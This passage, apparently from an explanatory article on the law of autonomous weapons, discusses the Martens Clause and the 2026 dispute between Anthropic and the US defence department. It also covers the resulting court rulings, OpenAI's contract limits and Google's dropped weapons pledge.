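The call by 163 states for negotiations is better evidence than a poll, but it suggests that those governments don't think the Martens Clause already prohibits these weapons. If they did, they would have less need to negotiate a prohibition. The middle reading of the clause seems more useful. It could help a court decide, for instance, whether "feasible" precautions include sending a machine closer to see what a child is holding.

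### What AI companies allow

Companies that supply AI can impose limits that the law doesn't. In early 2026, the US defence department demanded that the AI company Anthropic let it use the Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to run such weapons and cannot be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. He did not claim that the weapons are wrong in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

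The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how the military makes operational decisions. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency without the supplier's approval. The counterargument is that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the department can buy from someone else.

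President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked these measures and found that the government had likely retaliated unlawfully against the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Neither court ruled on which rules autonomous weapons should follow.

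OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department soon after the talks with Anthropic broke down. The contract language it published allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause may permit a good deal, because Directive 3000.09 requires so little. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves, which is a stronger limit in practice because a machine at a bridge may lose its connection. Google had also moved toward allowing weapons work a year earlier, when it removed from its published principles a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

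Amodei's stated reason for refusing is performance, so his objection to autonomous weapons would largely disappear if a future model identified targets more reliably than trained soldiers. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would still apply. A company's terms are also much easier to change than a treaty, and they restrict only its own products. An army that dislikes them can use another supplier or download a model published for anyone to run.
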